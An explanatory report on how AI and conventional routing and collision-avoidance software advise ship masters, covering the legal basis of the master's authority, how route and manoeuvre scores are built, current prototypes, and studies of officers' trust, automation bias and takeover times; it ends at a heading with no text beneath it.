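# AI recommendations and the authority of the ship's master

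## Who commands a ship?

The person in command of a merchant ship is its master, whom most people ashore call the captain. Masters have always taken advice on where to steer and how fast to go. A growing part of that advice now comes from software, which proposes routes across an ocean, speeds to meet an arrival time and turns to keep clear of other ships. Some of this software follows rules that a programmer wrote, and some, called artificial intelligence (AI), learns from data. The master is formally free to refuse most of its proposals, but in practice that freedom depends on who else wants the proposal followed, who sees the refusal and who has to explain the result.

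### An approach to port

In an imaginary case, a loaded bulk carrier is twelve hours from a busy port, fog is forecast, and a berth will be free at six the next morning. Seven parties influence the ship's movement, and their messages differ in how far they bind the recipient. Information is a fact the recipient may use as they see fit. A recommendation is a proposed route, speed or manoeuvre the recipient may refuse. An instruction is a direction the recipient must follow unless a recognised exception applies.

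| Who | Part in the approach | Force of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Commands the ship, settles the plan for the approach, takes over on the bridge when needed | Instructs the crew |
| Officer of the watch | Runs the bridge for a set number of hours, checks position and traffic, calls the master when in doubt | Informs the master and recommends; instructs the helmsman and lookout |
| Company | Operates the ship, writes its safety procedures, follows its progress from an office | Instructs on most matters, but may not block a safety decision |
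| Charterer | Hires the ship and wants it alongside at six | Instructs on commercial employment, such as which port and by when |
| Weather-routing service | Sends a route and speed based on forecasts and the ship's performance | Recommends |
| Pilot | Boards near the port and directs the navigation from local knowledge | Gives helm and engine orders that the crew normally carries out, while the master stays in command |
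| Vessel traffic service (VTS) | Monitors shipping in the area from shore | Informs, advises and warns; in some cases instructs |

Deck officers do much of the work that navigation software now helps with. TNO (2019), a Dutch research institute, describes them as responsible for passage planning and the watches at sea, under the master's direct management. A recommended route may therefore shape the plan before the master sees it.

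Under the definition in the Irish Statute Book, the company can be the shipowner, or a manager or bareboat charterer (one who hires the ship without a crew) who has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. The charterer in the imaginary approach has hired the ship with its crew. It gives commercial orders, and the company runs the ship.

The weather-routing service sends a route as a recommendation, but the route becomes an instruction if the charterer orders the ship to follow the service's advice. A master who then departs from it needs a reason that the charterer has to accept. Safety is such a reason, and four official texts explain why.

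### What the law protects

The plainest protection of the master's authority is regulation 34-1 in chapter V of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. Under the current English text in Overheid.nl's *Internationaal Verdrag voor de beveiliging van mensenlevens op zee, 1974* (1974), the Dutch government's online edition, the owner, the charterer, the operating company and "any other person" may not prevent or restrict the master from taking or carrying out a decision that is necessary, "in the master's professional judgement", to keep people at sea safe and protect the marine environment. The master does not have to convince the company first. The rule also applies more widely than most of the convention, which generally covers passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages. *Draft MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 2 Navigation*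 (2026), from the British authorities, lists it among the regulations that apply to all ships.

The regulation protects only decisions about safety or the environment. If the charterer wants a bulk carrier to sail at 13 knots to reach its berth on time, the regulation covers a master who slows to 9 because of fog. It does not cover a master who slows to 12 because he thinks the charterer is wasting fuel, and he has to argue that point under the contract. An earlier British version, in BAILII's *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (1997), was narrower. It protected decisions necessary for "the safe navigation of the ship" and left out the marine environment.

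The regulation has two further limits that are directly relevant to software. It bars people from preventing or restricting the master's decision, and a recommendation on a screen does neither. It also does not cover what may happen to the master afterwards. One could argue that a threat of dismissal restricts a decision as much as a locked control does, but the text is unclear on this point.

The preceding regulation also requires the master to ensure, before sailing, that the voyage has been planned with the proper charts and publications. The plan must leave enough sea room and account for known hazards and bad weather. If the route comes from an outside supplier, the master is still responsible for checking it before the ship sails.

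The second text is the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which obliges companies to run a documented safety management system. The foreword to the International Maritime Organization's *ISM Code* (2018) traces the code to the late 1980s, when accident investigations had revealed major errors by management. The drafters had to involve the shore office more in safety without displacing the master. In guidelines that preceded the code, IMO (1989) recognised that the master has "the overriding responsibility for the safe operation of the ship" and called on companies to provide the support and authority the job requires. The code became mandatory on 1 July 1998. Under paragraph 5.2, quoted in full in *Macneil's Seamanship Examiner*, a book for officers preparing for oral examinations, the company should establish in its system that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility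 to make decisions" on safety and pollution prevention, and to ask the company for help as necessary.

This authority extends beyond steering. *Using the Master's Overriding Authority*, a training guide from the International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members are mutual insurers that cover shipowners' liabilities, applies the clause to mooring (tying up the ship). Like the SOLAS regulation, paragraph 5.2 covers safety and pollution but not trade. It also takes effect indirectly, through a manual that the company writes. As Marine Link explains, the code requires the company to define the master's duties too, including verifying that the crew observes the specified requirements and reporting defects in the system to shore. The master is therefore chiefly responsible for enforcing the company's manual, and is also the only person aboard who may depart from it.

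A ferry company's *Job Description Master* (2025) describes the master as "the ultimate authority on board the ship", who may take whatever decision he or she considers necessary for safety and the marine environment. It also makes the master the owner's direct representative, who must protect the owner's interests. The two roles usually agree, but they may conflict on a foggy night when a berth is waiting. The job description contains no rule for telling when one role ends and the other begins.

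Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires a country to take measures to ensure that each ship flying its flag is "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications, including in seamanship and navigation. It is the broadest of the four provisions and the least useful in an argument with the office, because it is addressed to governments and does not rank the master's view against the charterer's. The legal commentary on i-law describes it as a list of the flag state's obligations. Its wording assumes that someone qualified has charge of each ship, which is awkward for ships without a crew and is part of the background to the IMO's new non-mandatory code for autonomous ships. A later paragraph, which IMO's *Selected Bibliography Of UNCLOS Requirements And Recommendations Related To Marine Safety Investigation* reproduces, requires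 the flag state to have an inquiry held after certain serious casualties on the high seas.

The last of the four is Rule 2 of the collision regulations (COLREG), the international rules on how ships keep clear of each other. Part (a), as given in North of England P&I Association's *Rule 2* (2016), allows the vessel, its owner, its master and its crew no excuse for neglecting the rules or any precaution that ordinary seamanship or the special circumstances require. Part (b) requires them to take account of all dangers and of the limits of the ships involved, which may make a departure from the rules necessary. IALA COLREG's *Rule 2*, a plain-language guide, explains that a ship may depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, and that a ship that kept to every other rule can still be at fault for neglecting a precaution. So a program that proposes a manoeuvre fully in line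 with the steering rules has not done everything Rule 2 requires, because somebody must still consider whether the particular ship and its circumstances, such as fog or a fishing boat ahead, call for something else.

Rule 2, however, does not give anyone command. It lists those who cannot escape the consequences, and the list does not include the charterer, the routing service or the software maker. They may still be liable under other law.

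### Authority, influence and accountability

Together, the four texts are fairly clear about who may decide but much less informative about who does in practice. Command clarity, a working term, means that everyone involved knows who decides a matter and on whose information. A ship can satisfy all four texts and still lack command clarity, because three things that people tend to treat as one may not all rest with the same person: formal authority (the legal right to decide), practical influence (the power to shape what happens) and accountability (having to answer for the outcome).

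A master can have formal authority but little influence. *Mutual disrespect* (Linington, 2019) reports on Cardiff University research that included about 2,500 questionnaires from maritime professionals in five countries. Almost a third of respondents said that shore staff had prevented them from acting in the best interests of the crew, and 18% said the same about the interests of the ship. In one case, a master asked to change course to avoid a typhoon, although under SOLAS he needed nobody's permission, and managers ashore resisted. The figures are based on seafarers' own accounts, and shore staff may remember some of these episodes differently. The pressure came from human managers, and the report attributes none of it to AI.

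Others can also influence a master's decisions without being accountable for them. Sunil Kapoor is chief operating officer of a shipping group, according to Cyprus Mail's *Authority and accountability no longer align in modern shipping executive says* (2026). In *Decisions by many, responsibility by one*, he describes a twenty-year-old ship that sailed to China via Cape Town, closely following weather-routing advice. It spent nearly ten days in severe weather and suffered structural damage. According to Kapoor, the master said he "was just following instructions" and had assumed that one of the owners, charterers and managers to whom he sent daily noon reports would step in.

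The routing service had given the master advice, but he took it as an instruction, which Kapoor blames on the commercial consequences that now follow any deviation. The story is one executive's recollection of an unnamed ship, and Kapoor does not mention AI. It also does not show the law failing, since nobody in it forbids the master to alter course. Paragraph 5.2 gave him the power to decide and to ask the company for help, and he used neither. He copied a report to a long list of people but did not ask any of them a question.

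In Kapoor's other example, the master was accountable for something he could barely influence. His refrigerated ship was carrying bananas, and he reported temperatures and ventilation every day to the charterers and to an expert they had appointed. The figures showed that the fruit was ripening too early. He was worried, but he was not a cargo specialist, he had followed his instructions, and he received no reply. When the cargo arrived overripe, he was expected to explain why. Overriding authority would probably not have helped him, because the ripening fruit did not endanger life or the marine environment.

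### Advice from people, from rules and from data

None of the four provisions distinguishes between kinds of adviser, but the source of advice matters a good deal to the person who has to judge it.

If a human weather router ashore recommends passing south of a storm, the master can ask how sure the router is of the forecast, mention that the ship rolls badly with the sea on the quarter, and hear whether the recommendation changes. The router may be wrong, tired or anxious to please a client, but experienced masters have practice judging such people.

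Fixed-rule software follows steps that a programmer set beforehand. For example, an alarm can monitor the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance that two ships will reach if neither changes course or speed. If the limit is one nautical mile, the alarm sounds for a predicted 0.9 miles but not for 1.1. The same inputs always produce the same result, and an officer who knows the limit knows why the alarm sounded. The rule may suit open water and be useless in a crowded strait, but people can at least find that fault by reading the rule.

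Developers build a system that learns from data by giving it many examples, such as past voyages with their weather, speed and fuel use. An automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, so nobody writes the decisive rule. The system may capture patterns that no programmer would have thought to write down, including how a particular hull behaves in a head sea. It may also do badly in conditions that were rare in the examples, and its developers may be unable to give a short reason for a given answer. Retraining on new data can change the advice without changing how the screen looks. Many products combine learned and conventional methods, for example by using a learned estimate of fuel use in a conventional route calculation, so a master can learn little from the label "AI" about which part to doubt.

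### How a recommendation can weaken command

A recommendation does not change the master's legal powers, but it changes the circumstances in which he or she uses them, first by creating a default. Before the routing service sends its track, the master chooses among several courses and needs a reason for whichever one he or she takes. Afterwards, the master needs to explain only a departure from the track. The ship also now transmits its course and speed continuously to the office, so managers can, as Linington describes, scrutinise and second-guess decisions that seafarers once took alone. They can immediately see the hours and fuel spent on a cautious detour, but not the damage it avoided.

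Fear of blame then constrains the master's decisions in a way that no order lawfully could. In *'Between a rock and a hard place'*, Sampson, Turgo and colleagues (2019) drew on 303 interviews in which officers and engineers on cargo ships responded to realistic scenarios. They concluded that lost trust and the fears that go with it produce a degree of organisational paralysis in officers' decisions. They studied bureaucracy and surveillance by people, so applying the finding to software advice is an inference, though a reasonable one where the same office monitors whether the ship complies.

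Relying on recommendations can also weaken a master's judgement over time. Norwegian SciTech News (2020) reported a study in which a seafarer described procedures that left him few chances to use his experience, so crews may be unprepared for situations the procedures do not cover. The legal protection depends on the master's judgement, because Regulation 34-1 protects a decision that the master judges necessary. A master who has no independent view of the weather and cannot find out why the program chose its track still has the right to refuse it, but has little basis for doing so.

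Advice from shore can still help a master. The IMO recognised in 1983, in a resolution that the *Draft MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 2 Navigation* still cites, that weather routeing can aid safety, and the ISM Code exists because offices had once been too little involved. A master may well command better with a good forecast and a second opinion. Splash247's *The master's responsibility*, written by a seafarer and technologist, welcomes the new tools and predicts that they will keep shifting power from ship to shore, but argues that offices which erode the master's power to decide must also take a share of the responsibility. How far the tools already erode that power on board is still under study. The Nautical Institute's *STEER Project* (2026), begun with Lloyd's Register Foundation in 2025, is asking seafarers how new systems affect their work, fatigue and stress.

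## How does software choose the route or manoeuvre it recommends?

To judge a recommendation, a master needs some idea of how the software reached it. Route software and collision software both predict what would happen under each of many options, score each prediction and display the option with the best score. Route software does this over days and oceans, and collision software over minutes and a few miles. People decide what counts towards the score, so a master may disagree with the advice without disputing the calculations.

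### From forecast to route

Weather routing starts with a forecast, a grid of predicted wind, waves and currents for every few hours of the voyage. A model of the ship then converts those conditions into speed and fuel use. Marijan, Mohammed and Zaman (2026), in *Estimation and Optimization of Ship Fuel Consumption in Maritime*, describe the usual physical calculation. It adds up the resistance from calm water, wind, waves, shallow water and growth on the hull, and turns the total into engine power and then fuel:

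Power = resistance × speed ÷ propulsive efficiency

Fuel = power × specific fuel consumption × time

Propulsive efficiency is the share of engine power that pushes the ship forward, and specific fuel consumption is the fuel the engine burns per unit of energy it produces. In calm water, resistance rises roughly with the square of speed, so power rises roughly with the cube. By that rule, slowing from 14 knots to 13 cuts daily fuel use by about 20%. The passage takes longer, so the saving over the whole passage is about 14%. Marijan and colleagues cite evidence that the cubic rule no longer fits after a ship has been in service for about a year. Developers can instead train a model on records of speed, draught, weather and fuel use, or use a learned model to correct the physical one.

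The software then searches for the best route. Even a grid of 20 columns with 10 points in each allows 10²⁰ routes, too many to check one by one. The isochrone method is an old shortcut. The program works out how far the ship could get on each heading in, say, six hours, joins the outermost points into a line, and repeats the process from that line until it reaches the destination. It then traces the steps back to find the fastest route.

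Dynamic programming, a form of graph search, usually works backwards from the destination. For each point x and time t on the grid, the program calculates the lowest remaining cost J:

J(x, t) = minimum over x′ of [c(x, x′, t) + J(x′, t′)]

Here x′ is a possible next point, t′ is the arrival time there and c is the cost of the leg to x′. If each column has a fixed arrival time, the 20-column grid needs only about 2,000 leg calculations. This finds the best route on the grid, though a better one may run between the points. *Uncertainty in marine weather routing* (2019) treats this grid error and uncertainty about the craft's performance as sources of uncertainty in a sailing craft's predicted voyage times.

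A third family, evolutionary methods, generates hundreds of complete routes, scores them and produces new ones close to the best. Precioso, Suárez and colleagues (2026), in *BERS*, combine this with a second stage that shifts individual waypoints. They entered a comparison in which ten teams planned 366 daily departures on two ocean crossings. Six teams used dynamic programming, two used genetic algorithms (an evolutionary method) and one used isochrones. BERS came within 1.1% of the winner, which used a different method, on energy use. At least in that test, where every team had the same objective, the difference in search method had little effect on how these two entries performed.

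### What the score leaves out

The way software scores routes can greatly change which one it recommends. *Operational Optimal Ship Routing Using a Hybrid Parallel Genetic Algorithm* (2008) uses a single weight to balance voyage time against crew comfort. At 1 only time counts, and at 0 only comfort does. The same ship with the same forecast can therefore get two different routes, each optimal for the weight chosen.

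Safety limits can work in the same way. A hard limit removes a route from consideration, while a soft limit only makes it more expensive. In the ocean tests by Precioso and colleagues, winds above 20 metres per second and significant wave heights (roughly the average of the highest third of waves) above 7 metres were "penalized, not rejected". The penalty in the first stage of the search is:

Penalty = a × (highest wave − 7)² + b × (strongest wind − 20)²

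Each term is zero below its limit, and a and b are weights that the designers choose. A route with 6.9-metre waves gets no wave penalty, and the penalty for 9-metre waves is four times that for 8-metre waves. Whether 8 metres is acceptable depends on how a compares with the price of the fuel saved. This stage counts only the worst moment, so an hour in 8-metre waves scores the same as two days in them. The second stage takes duration into account. The limits came from the benchmark, and commercial services may set theirs differently.

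An example with invented figures shows how much can depend on one entry. A bulk carrier can take a short route through a storm area or a safer route that is 250 nautical miles longer. On either route, it makes 14 knots, burns 35 tonnes of fuel a day at 600 dollars a tonne, and costs 15,000 dollars a day to hire.

| Item | Calculation | Extra for the longer route |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 250 ÷ 14 | 17.9 hours (0.744 days) |
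| Fuel | 0.744 × 35 × $600 | about $15,600 |
| Hire | 0.744 × $15,000 | about $11,200 |
| Total cost | | about $26,800 |

Suppose heavy-weather damage would cost 2 million dollars. The longer route, which costs 26,800 dollars more, pays for itself if it lowers the chance of damage by more than about 1.3 percentage points (26,800 ÷ 2,000,000). If the chance is 3% on the short route and 1% on the longer one, the longer route avoids an expected 40,000 dollars of damage, for an expected net saving of 13,200 dollars.

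A program with those damage figures recommends the longer route. If nobody entered them, the program counts the damage as zero and recommends the short route as 26,800 dollars cheaper. Neither result is a malfunction. A master who receives only waypoints, speeds and an arrival time cannot tell whether the software calculated that the damage would be small or never counted it. With a wave limit of 7 metres, the score could still leave out some risk to that ship and cargo, because a forecast of 6.5 metres adds nothing to it.

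Software may leave out hull damage simply because it is minimising the charterer's costs. Under a time charter, the charterer typically pays for hire and fuel, while hull damage falls first on the owner and its insurers. The example also leaves out injuries to the crew, which most masters would put first, and it probably overstates the extra cost of avoiding heavy weather, since rough seas tend to raise fuel use on the short route. A master who doubts a route could ask the service what cost or limit it applied to heavy weather.

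### Old forecasts and wrong ships

Even a well-chosen score is unreliable if the predictions behind it are wrong. If a storm travels 5 knots faster than forecast, after a day it is 120 nautical miles ahead of its predicted position. A new forecast would correct this, but *SWR-Viz* (2025) notes that limited connectivity at sea makes updates harder to get. It proposes an AI model that uses current conditions to forecast waves several hours ahead and supplies those forecasts to a conventional routing program. They may help with the next watch, but they cannot replace a forecast for the rest of an ocean crossing.

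Tests can hide the effect of forecast errors. Precioso and colleagues report that their routes cut propulsive energy by 23–59% compared with the shortest path over the globe, but they used reconstructed weather from 2024, which gave the program the equivalent of a perfect forecast. Their ship was also an 88-metre cargo vessel, fitted with rigid sails in some tests. For ordinary ships, they cite an International Maritime Organization estimate of 0–5% savings and a 5.5% average reported by routing companies themselves, worth about $17,700 per voyage for a deep-sea bulk carrier.

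Errors in the ship model can be as large as those savings. Among the learned fuel models that Marijan and colleagues review, one has a prediction error of 5% and another an average error of 7.5%. One team reports an almost perfect fit, but its inputs include the engine's fuel-flow readings, which aren't available before a voyage. The training records also have weaknesses, because crews enter noon reports by hand once a day and sensors drift.

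An error that affects every route equally does little harm to the comparison between them. Errors that vary with the weather are more dangerous. For example, a model that underestimates how much a particular hull slows down in head seas will make a stormy route look faster and cheaper than it is. A model trained mostly on data from moderate weather may make this error.

### From radar echo to manoeuvre

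Collision-avoidance software must first find the other ships. Radar picks up echoes from vessels, even those that transmit nothing. The automatic identification system (AIS) receives the identity, position, course and speed that other ships broadcast. Cameras help identify objects. A tracking program then links successive detections to estimate how each object is moving. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) reports a test on the water in which a radar tracker fed these estimates to a planner, which set the vessel's speed and course.

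From each target's track, the software calculates the CPA and the time until the ships reach it (TCPA). If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity, the standard formulas are:

TCPA = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²

CPA = |r + v × TCPA|

The dot product r · v is the product of the east components plus the product of the north components. The formulas hold as long as both ships keep their course and speed.

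For example, a ship is heading north at 14 knots. Another ship, 4 miles east and 6 miles north of it, is heading west at 10 knots. Then r is (4, 6) and v is (−10, −14), which gives a TCPA of about 25 minutes and a CPA of 0.23 miles. That is far too close for most masters, and the ship heading north has to give way because the other is on its starboard side.

The software repeats the calculation for other courses and speeds. An immediate turn of 10 degrees to starboard raises the CPA to just over 1 mile, and a turn of 30 degrees raises it to about 2.6 miles. If a 1-mile margin were the only requirement, the software would choose the smaller turn because it loses less time. But 10 degrees may not be enough to satisfy Rule 8 of COLREG, as reproduced in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022), which requires an alteration large enough, where circumstances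 allow, for the other ship to notice it readily by eye or on radar.

Designers therefore add the rules to the score. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, describe a common method that simulates a limited set of courses and speeds and ranks them by a combination of three costs:

Score = a × collision risk + b × COLREG penalty + c × effort of the manoeuvre

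The program recommends the manoeuvre with the lowest score. If b is high, that is the 30-degree turn, and if c is high, it may be the 10-degree turn. Rule 8 also refers to "good seamanship" and passing at a "safe distance", and somebody has to turn those phrases into numbers before the program can use them.

Other systems learn from data or simulated encounters. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes work using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, earning rewards for good outcomes. Researchers have included compliance with COLREG among the goals. The designers still choose the balance between safety and efficiency, but they set it during training, so an officer on board has no simple formula to inspect.

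None of these methods helps with a target that the sensors miss. A small fibreglass boat without AIS may return a weak radar echo that is lost among the echoes from the waves. The program then calculates no CPA for it, and the display looks as if the boat were not there. AIS reports can also have gaps or contain false positions.

The other ship's intentions are harder still to account for. Suppose the ship heading north makes its 30-degree turn and the other ship turns 60 degrees to port at the same moment, perhaps to enter a channel. The CPA falls from 2.6 miles to less than half a mile. The software can recalculate once it detects the turn, but by then less time remains for avoiding action. An officer who knows the area might have expected the turn, or called the other ship to ask what it intended.

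### Two current designs

SMART-SEA, a prototype from Texas A&M University, concentrates on fixed hazards such as oil platforms and disused wellheads. According to Texas A&M Engineering's *Avoiding marine collisions with SMART-SEA* (2025), a machine-learning tool identifies and classifies stationary objects in raw radar images. A second model estimates how the vessel will manoeuvre, using seafarers' experience, fluid-dynamics calculations and patterns learned from past vessel movements. The system then recommends how and when to turn, and the officer decides and steers. The recommendation also accounts for the seafarer's experience, so two officers could in principle get different advice about the same platform.

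New Atlas' *AI co-pilot uses machine learning to reduce deadly sea collisions* says the program bases its advice on a modified velocity obstacle, which is the set of courses and speeds that would lead to a collision. The program picks a safe course and speed from outside that set. New Atlas also mentions detection of moving objects, but the university describes detection of stationary objects only, and its description is the safer guide to what the prototype can do.

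The test evidence is thin. The researchers tried the system aboard one research vessel, the *Trident*, and the university says that "preliminary data" support it as a way to reduce collisions, but gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of encounters. The university also says the system detects stationary objects in all weather, while the American Society of Naval Engineers' *SMART-SEA*, announcing a May 2026 webinar, lists all-weather use among the team's hopes. The Maritime Executive's *Texas A&M Researchers Develop "Smart" Collision-Avoidance System* (2026) reports that the current design is for large merchant ships, which respond to the helm very differently from a research vessel.

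Christensen and colleagues address conditions that a geometric program cannot interpret. A flag that warns of divers appears on radar as a small object, but a seafarer knows it means people may be under the water nearby. The researchers used vision-language models, AI systems trained on large collections of images and text, to interpret such scenes. Their system takes one camera image, draws up to 15 short paths across open water and has the model choose one or hold position. They designed it for autonomous and remotely supervised vessels, to cover the interval between an alarm and a human taking control, so it applies to a crewed bridge only by analogy.

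The test used 40 scenes from a single harbour, ten each with diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The fires and signs were AI-generated additions to real photographs. At least 11 people rated the paths in each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if 60% of them approved of it. The best model chose an acceptable path in 68% of scenes, compared with 50% for always taking the path furthest to starboard and 45% for always holding position. With so few scenes, the margins of error are wide and overlap, so the model's advantage is promising but uncertain.

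The models' best average score for recognising a hazard, its implications and a sensible general response was 0.87 out of 1, although another AI model did that grading. They did worse at choosing a specific path. The worst failures involved small and unusual objects. Nearly 64% of answers about diver flags fell into the lowest quarter of scores, compared with 1.4% of answers about fires. Some poor answers still contained plausible advice, such as slowing down or keeping clear, which an officer could easily mistake for understanding.

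The researchers also completed five runs of the diver-flag scenario on the water with a small research vessel. They raised the alarm by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to answer. In that time the test vessel, moving at 1 knot, would cover about 15 metres, while a bulk carrier at 14 knots would cover more than 200. Faster models answered in under ten seconds but scored somewhat lower, and models released since these tests may do better. The researchers did not test night, rain, glare or hazards outside the camera's view.

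### What is already on board

Merchant ships have long carried radars that calculate CPA and TCPA, and commercial weather routing is an established service. Pilots' portable units and shore services' traffic-prediction tools use related calculations. BERS is not yet in operational use, and SMART-SEA and the vision-language system are still prototypes.

Several suppliers offer commercial collision-avoidance products. Marine Link's *Tech Talk* (2026) reports that Robosys Automation installed its VOYAGER AI navigation system in 2025 on a 26-metre crew transfer vessel, which is much smaller than a typical merchant ship. Anschütz says its automatic collision-avoidance system performed excellently in more than 250 scenarios in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord. Orca AI launched Co-Captain in November 2025 to let ships share warnings about severe weather, satellite-positioning interference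 and vessels without AIS. These reports do not show how many merchant ships use the products or how often their advice is wrong.

Kalevi Tervo of ABB, which also develops such technology, is more cautious about the electronic lookout. He told Marine Link that it is most useful when little is changing, as on the open sea in good weather. Robosys has compared its software with people in a bridge simulator, where participants tried to tell which courses humans had set. The company says that the software's choices fell in the middle of the range and that humans made the more extreme ones. This suggests that the software chooses courses much as people do, but the participants were not asked to look for mistakes.

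## Can officers tell when machine advice is wrong?

To find out whether officers catch bad advice, researchers would have to mix wrong recommendations with right ones and count how often officers follow each kind. They do not appear to have published such an experiment on recommended manoeuvres on a ship's bridge. They have asked officers what they think of machine advice, watched them use it in simulators and tested how well they understand it. The results give good reasons for concern, but they do not show how often officers would follow a wrong recommendation.

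### Bias, distrust and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and monitoring tasks overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they also act on its incorrect advice. Those findings come from conventional automation, but the report cites similar evidence for AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. On a ship's bridge, an officer with this bias might make a proposed turn without first looking at the radar or out of the window, or miss a fishing boat because no symbol marks it. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the display and who is accountable for the result, so a rate measured in a hospital is weak evidence for the rate on a ship.

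False alarms teach officers to dismiss warnings without checking them. Suppose a closest point of approach (CPA) alarm sounds 40 times in a week and only two of those encounters need action. An officer who silences every alarm without looking is right 38 times and learns that looking is wasted effort. An officer with this habit reaches for the button before locating the target. In *Smarter Ships* (2026), Morgan, a former marine engineer, describes engineers who face dozens of alarms in a watch and begin to filter them out. This is one man's professional opinion, mainly about engine rooms.

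An officer who has read the closest point of approach from a screen for years may have become slow at judging a crossing from compass bearings, and nobody will know until the screen fails. Morgan makes a similar point about engineers, who once learned on watch to recognise a failing pump by its vibration. To demonstrate such a decline on the bridge, researchers would have to test the same officers without the system over several years, but a typical simulator study lasts an afternoon.

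If designers make an alarm less sensitive to reduce false alarms, it will also miss more real dangers, and an officer who relies on it will not be looking for them.

### What officers say

Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed professional seafarers and nautical students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were masters or officers of the watch. Respondents imagined arriving on the bridge as master after the officer of the watch had called them too late. They looked at still chart and AIS images and wrote down what they would do, then saw the images again with a decision from a simulated AI assistant and the weight it gave to speed and rudder. One scenario was a clear encounter, and the other added four vessels, a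 fishing boat and a buoy.

Trust in the assistant was lukewarm. On a five-point scale, the median response was 2 (mild disagreement) to statements calling it unreliable, deceptive or otherwise suspect, and 3 (neutral) to positive statements. Trust was almost the same in both scenarios, and neither age nor sea experience made a statistically significant difference. Most respondents disagreed that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant's decision.

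The survey could not test whether that last answer reflects independence. The assistant was always right, and the respondents' own answers generally matched the expected ones, so they had little reason to change their minds. Their stable trust is equally hard to interpret, because the advice never got worse.

In their comments, respondents worried that an officer "would stop thinking by himself", that juniors would no longer learn to judge traffic, and that faulty sensors or false satellite positions would corrupt the advice. They clearly know about the danger, but they might not notice it at three in the morning.

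### What officers do in simulators

There is some evidence that people rely on automation more than their stated trust in it would suggest. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, by Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, covers 100 studies relevant to autonomous and remotely operated ships, published between 2015 and March 2025. It describes bridge-simulator exercises on cyber security in which 82.5% of cadets and 66.6% of experienced navigators reported only slight trust in automation. Many still trusted compromised systems during the first simulations, partly because instructors had set up the simulator and trainees rarely questioned it.

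These exercises come closest to a test with deliberately wrong advice, but they involved compromised navigation systems rather than a bad manoeuvre proposed by AI. The trainees also had more reason to trust their instructors' equipment than a crew has to trust a supplier's. Even so, officers usually join ships whose systems somebody else has configured, so they could easily keep the habit at sea.

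Other experiments test whether officers understand what a system is doing. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) had 34 navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Their paper, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, examines the effect of transparency, which means showing the user the system's reasoning and planned actions. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected task performance and situation awareness (knowing what is around the ship, what it means and what will probably happen next) but not mental workload.

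The thesis treats transparency as a prerequisite for safe supervision. *From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes and colleagues, 2025) interprets the experiment more cautiously, suggesting that transparency may improve awareness but that the benefit may depend on the traffic and on how much reasoning the display contains. It also cites an experiment by Madsen and colleagues in which transparency did not improve all levels of awareness equally. Understanding a plan is also only part of judging it. An officer may know exactly why the program recommends passing behind a ferry without noticing that the program has the ferry's position wrong.

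In *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) tested Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring, a commercial product that suggests changes of course or speed. Nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them students, worked through three simulated traffic scenarios of about 25 minutes each, with and without the product. Despite the word "Intelligent" in its name, it relies mainly on mathematical calculation, and it assumes that other ships will keep their course and speed.

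In group interviews, the navigators described the product as an advisory tool that helped them see how a traffic situation could unfold, which most navigators find difficult. Fifteen of them had favoured such support before the test, and none had opposed it. The weather was calm and the visibility was good. The study shows that a group already inclined to favour such support found the advice useful, but it does not show that the group navigated more safely.

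Participants steered all three ships in each scenario, so some suggestions may have gone out of date when another ship turned. A similar set-up could test officers' judgement more directly by counting how often they followed outdated suggestions, instead of asking whether they liked the product. *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) also relied on opinions. In a full bridge simulator, navigators tried a mock-up that drew suggested routes on an electronic chart, then said how trustworthy and understandable they found it.

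### How long it takes to take over

Spotting an error helps only if someone still has time to act. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues at Gdynia Maritime University (2025) studied what happens when an officer of the watch calls the master. They used these calls as a stand-in for an automated ship's request for a human to take control, because a master who was asleep in a cabin also takes over a ship that has been running without them. The handovers were between people, and the study did not test an AI system.

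The researchers used a questionnaire and did not measure response times. The 47 masters who replied estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. For the most stressful call they could remember, the averages were 3.1 minutes to take over and 8.1 minutes available. For the most recent emergency call, the averages were 3.2 minutes to take over and 10.3 minutes available.

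On average, that leaves five minutes to spare even in the most stressful cases. But some masters said they might need up to ten minutes in an emergency, which is more than the average time available in those cases. At 14 knots, a ship covers 0.7 nautical miles in three minutes and 2.3 in ten. More experienced masters did not give shorter estimates. The figures depend on memory and include the walk to the bridge, so they are a poor guide to how long an officer who is already there would need. The researchers cite work from other settings that suggests somebody already in the control room needs around 20 seconds or more.

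In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective. Only 18 rated the bridge alarms and messages as effective, and 11 rated them as ineffective. A colleague can explain that the tanker ahead has stopped answering the radio, whereas an alarm may give only a tone and a number. False alarms may have contributed to the low ratings, but the questionnaire did not establish the cause. An officer taking over from software would start with only the information on the displays.

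### The Lloyd's Register trial

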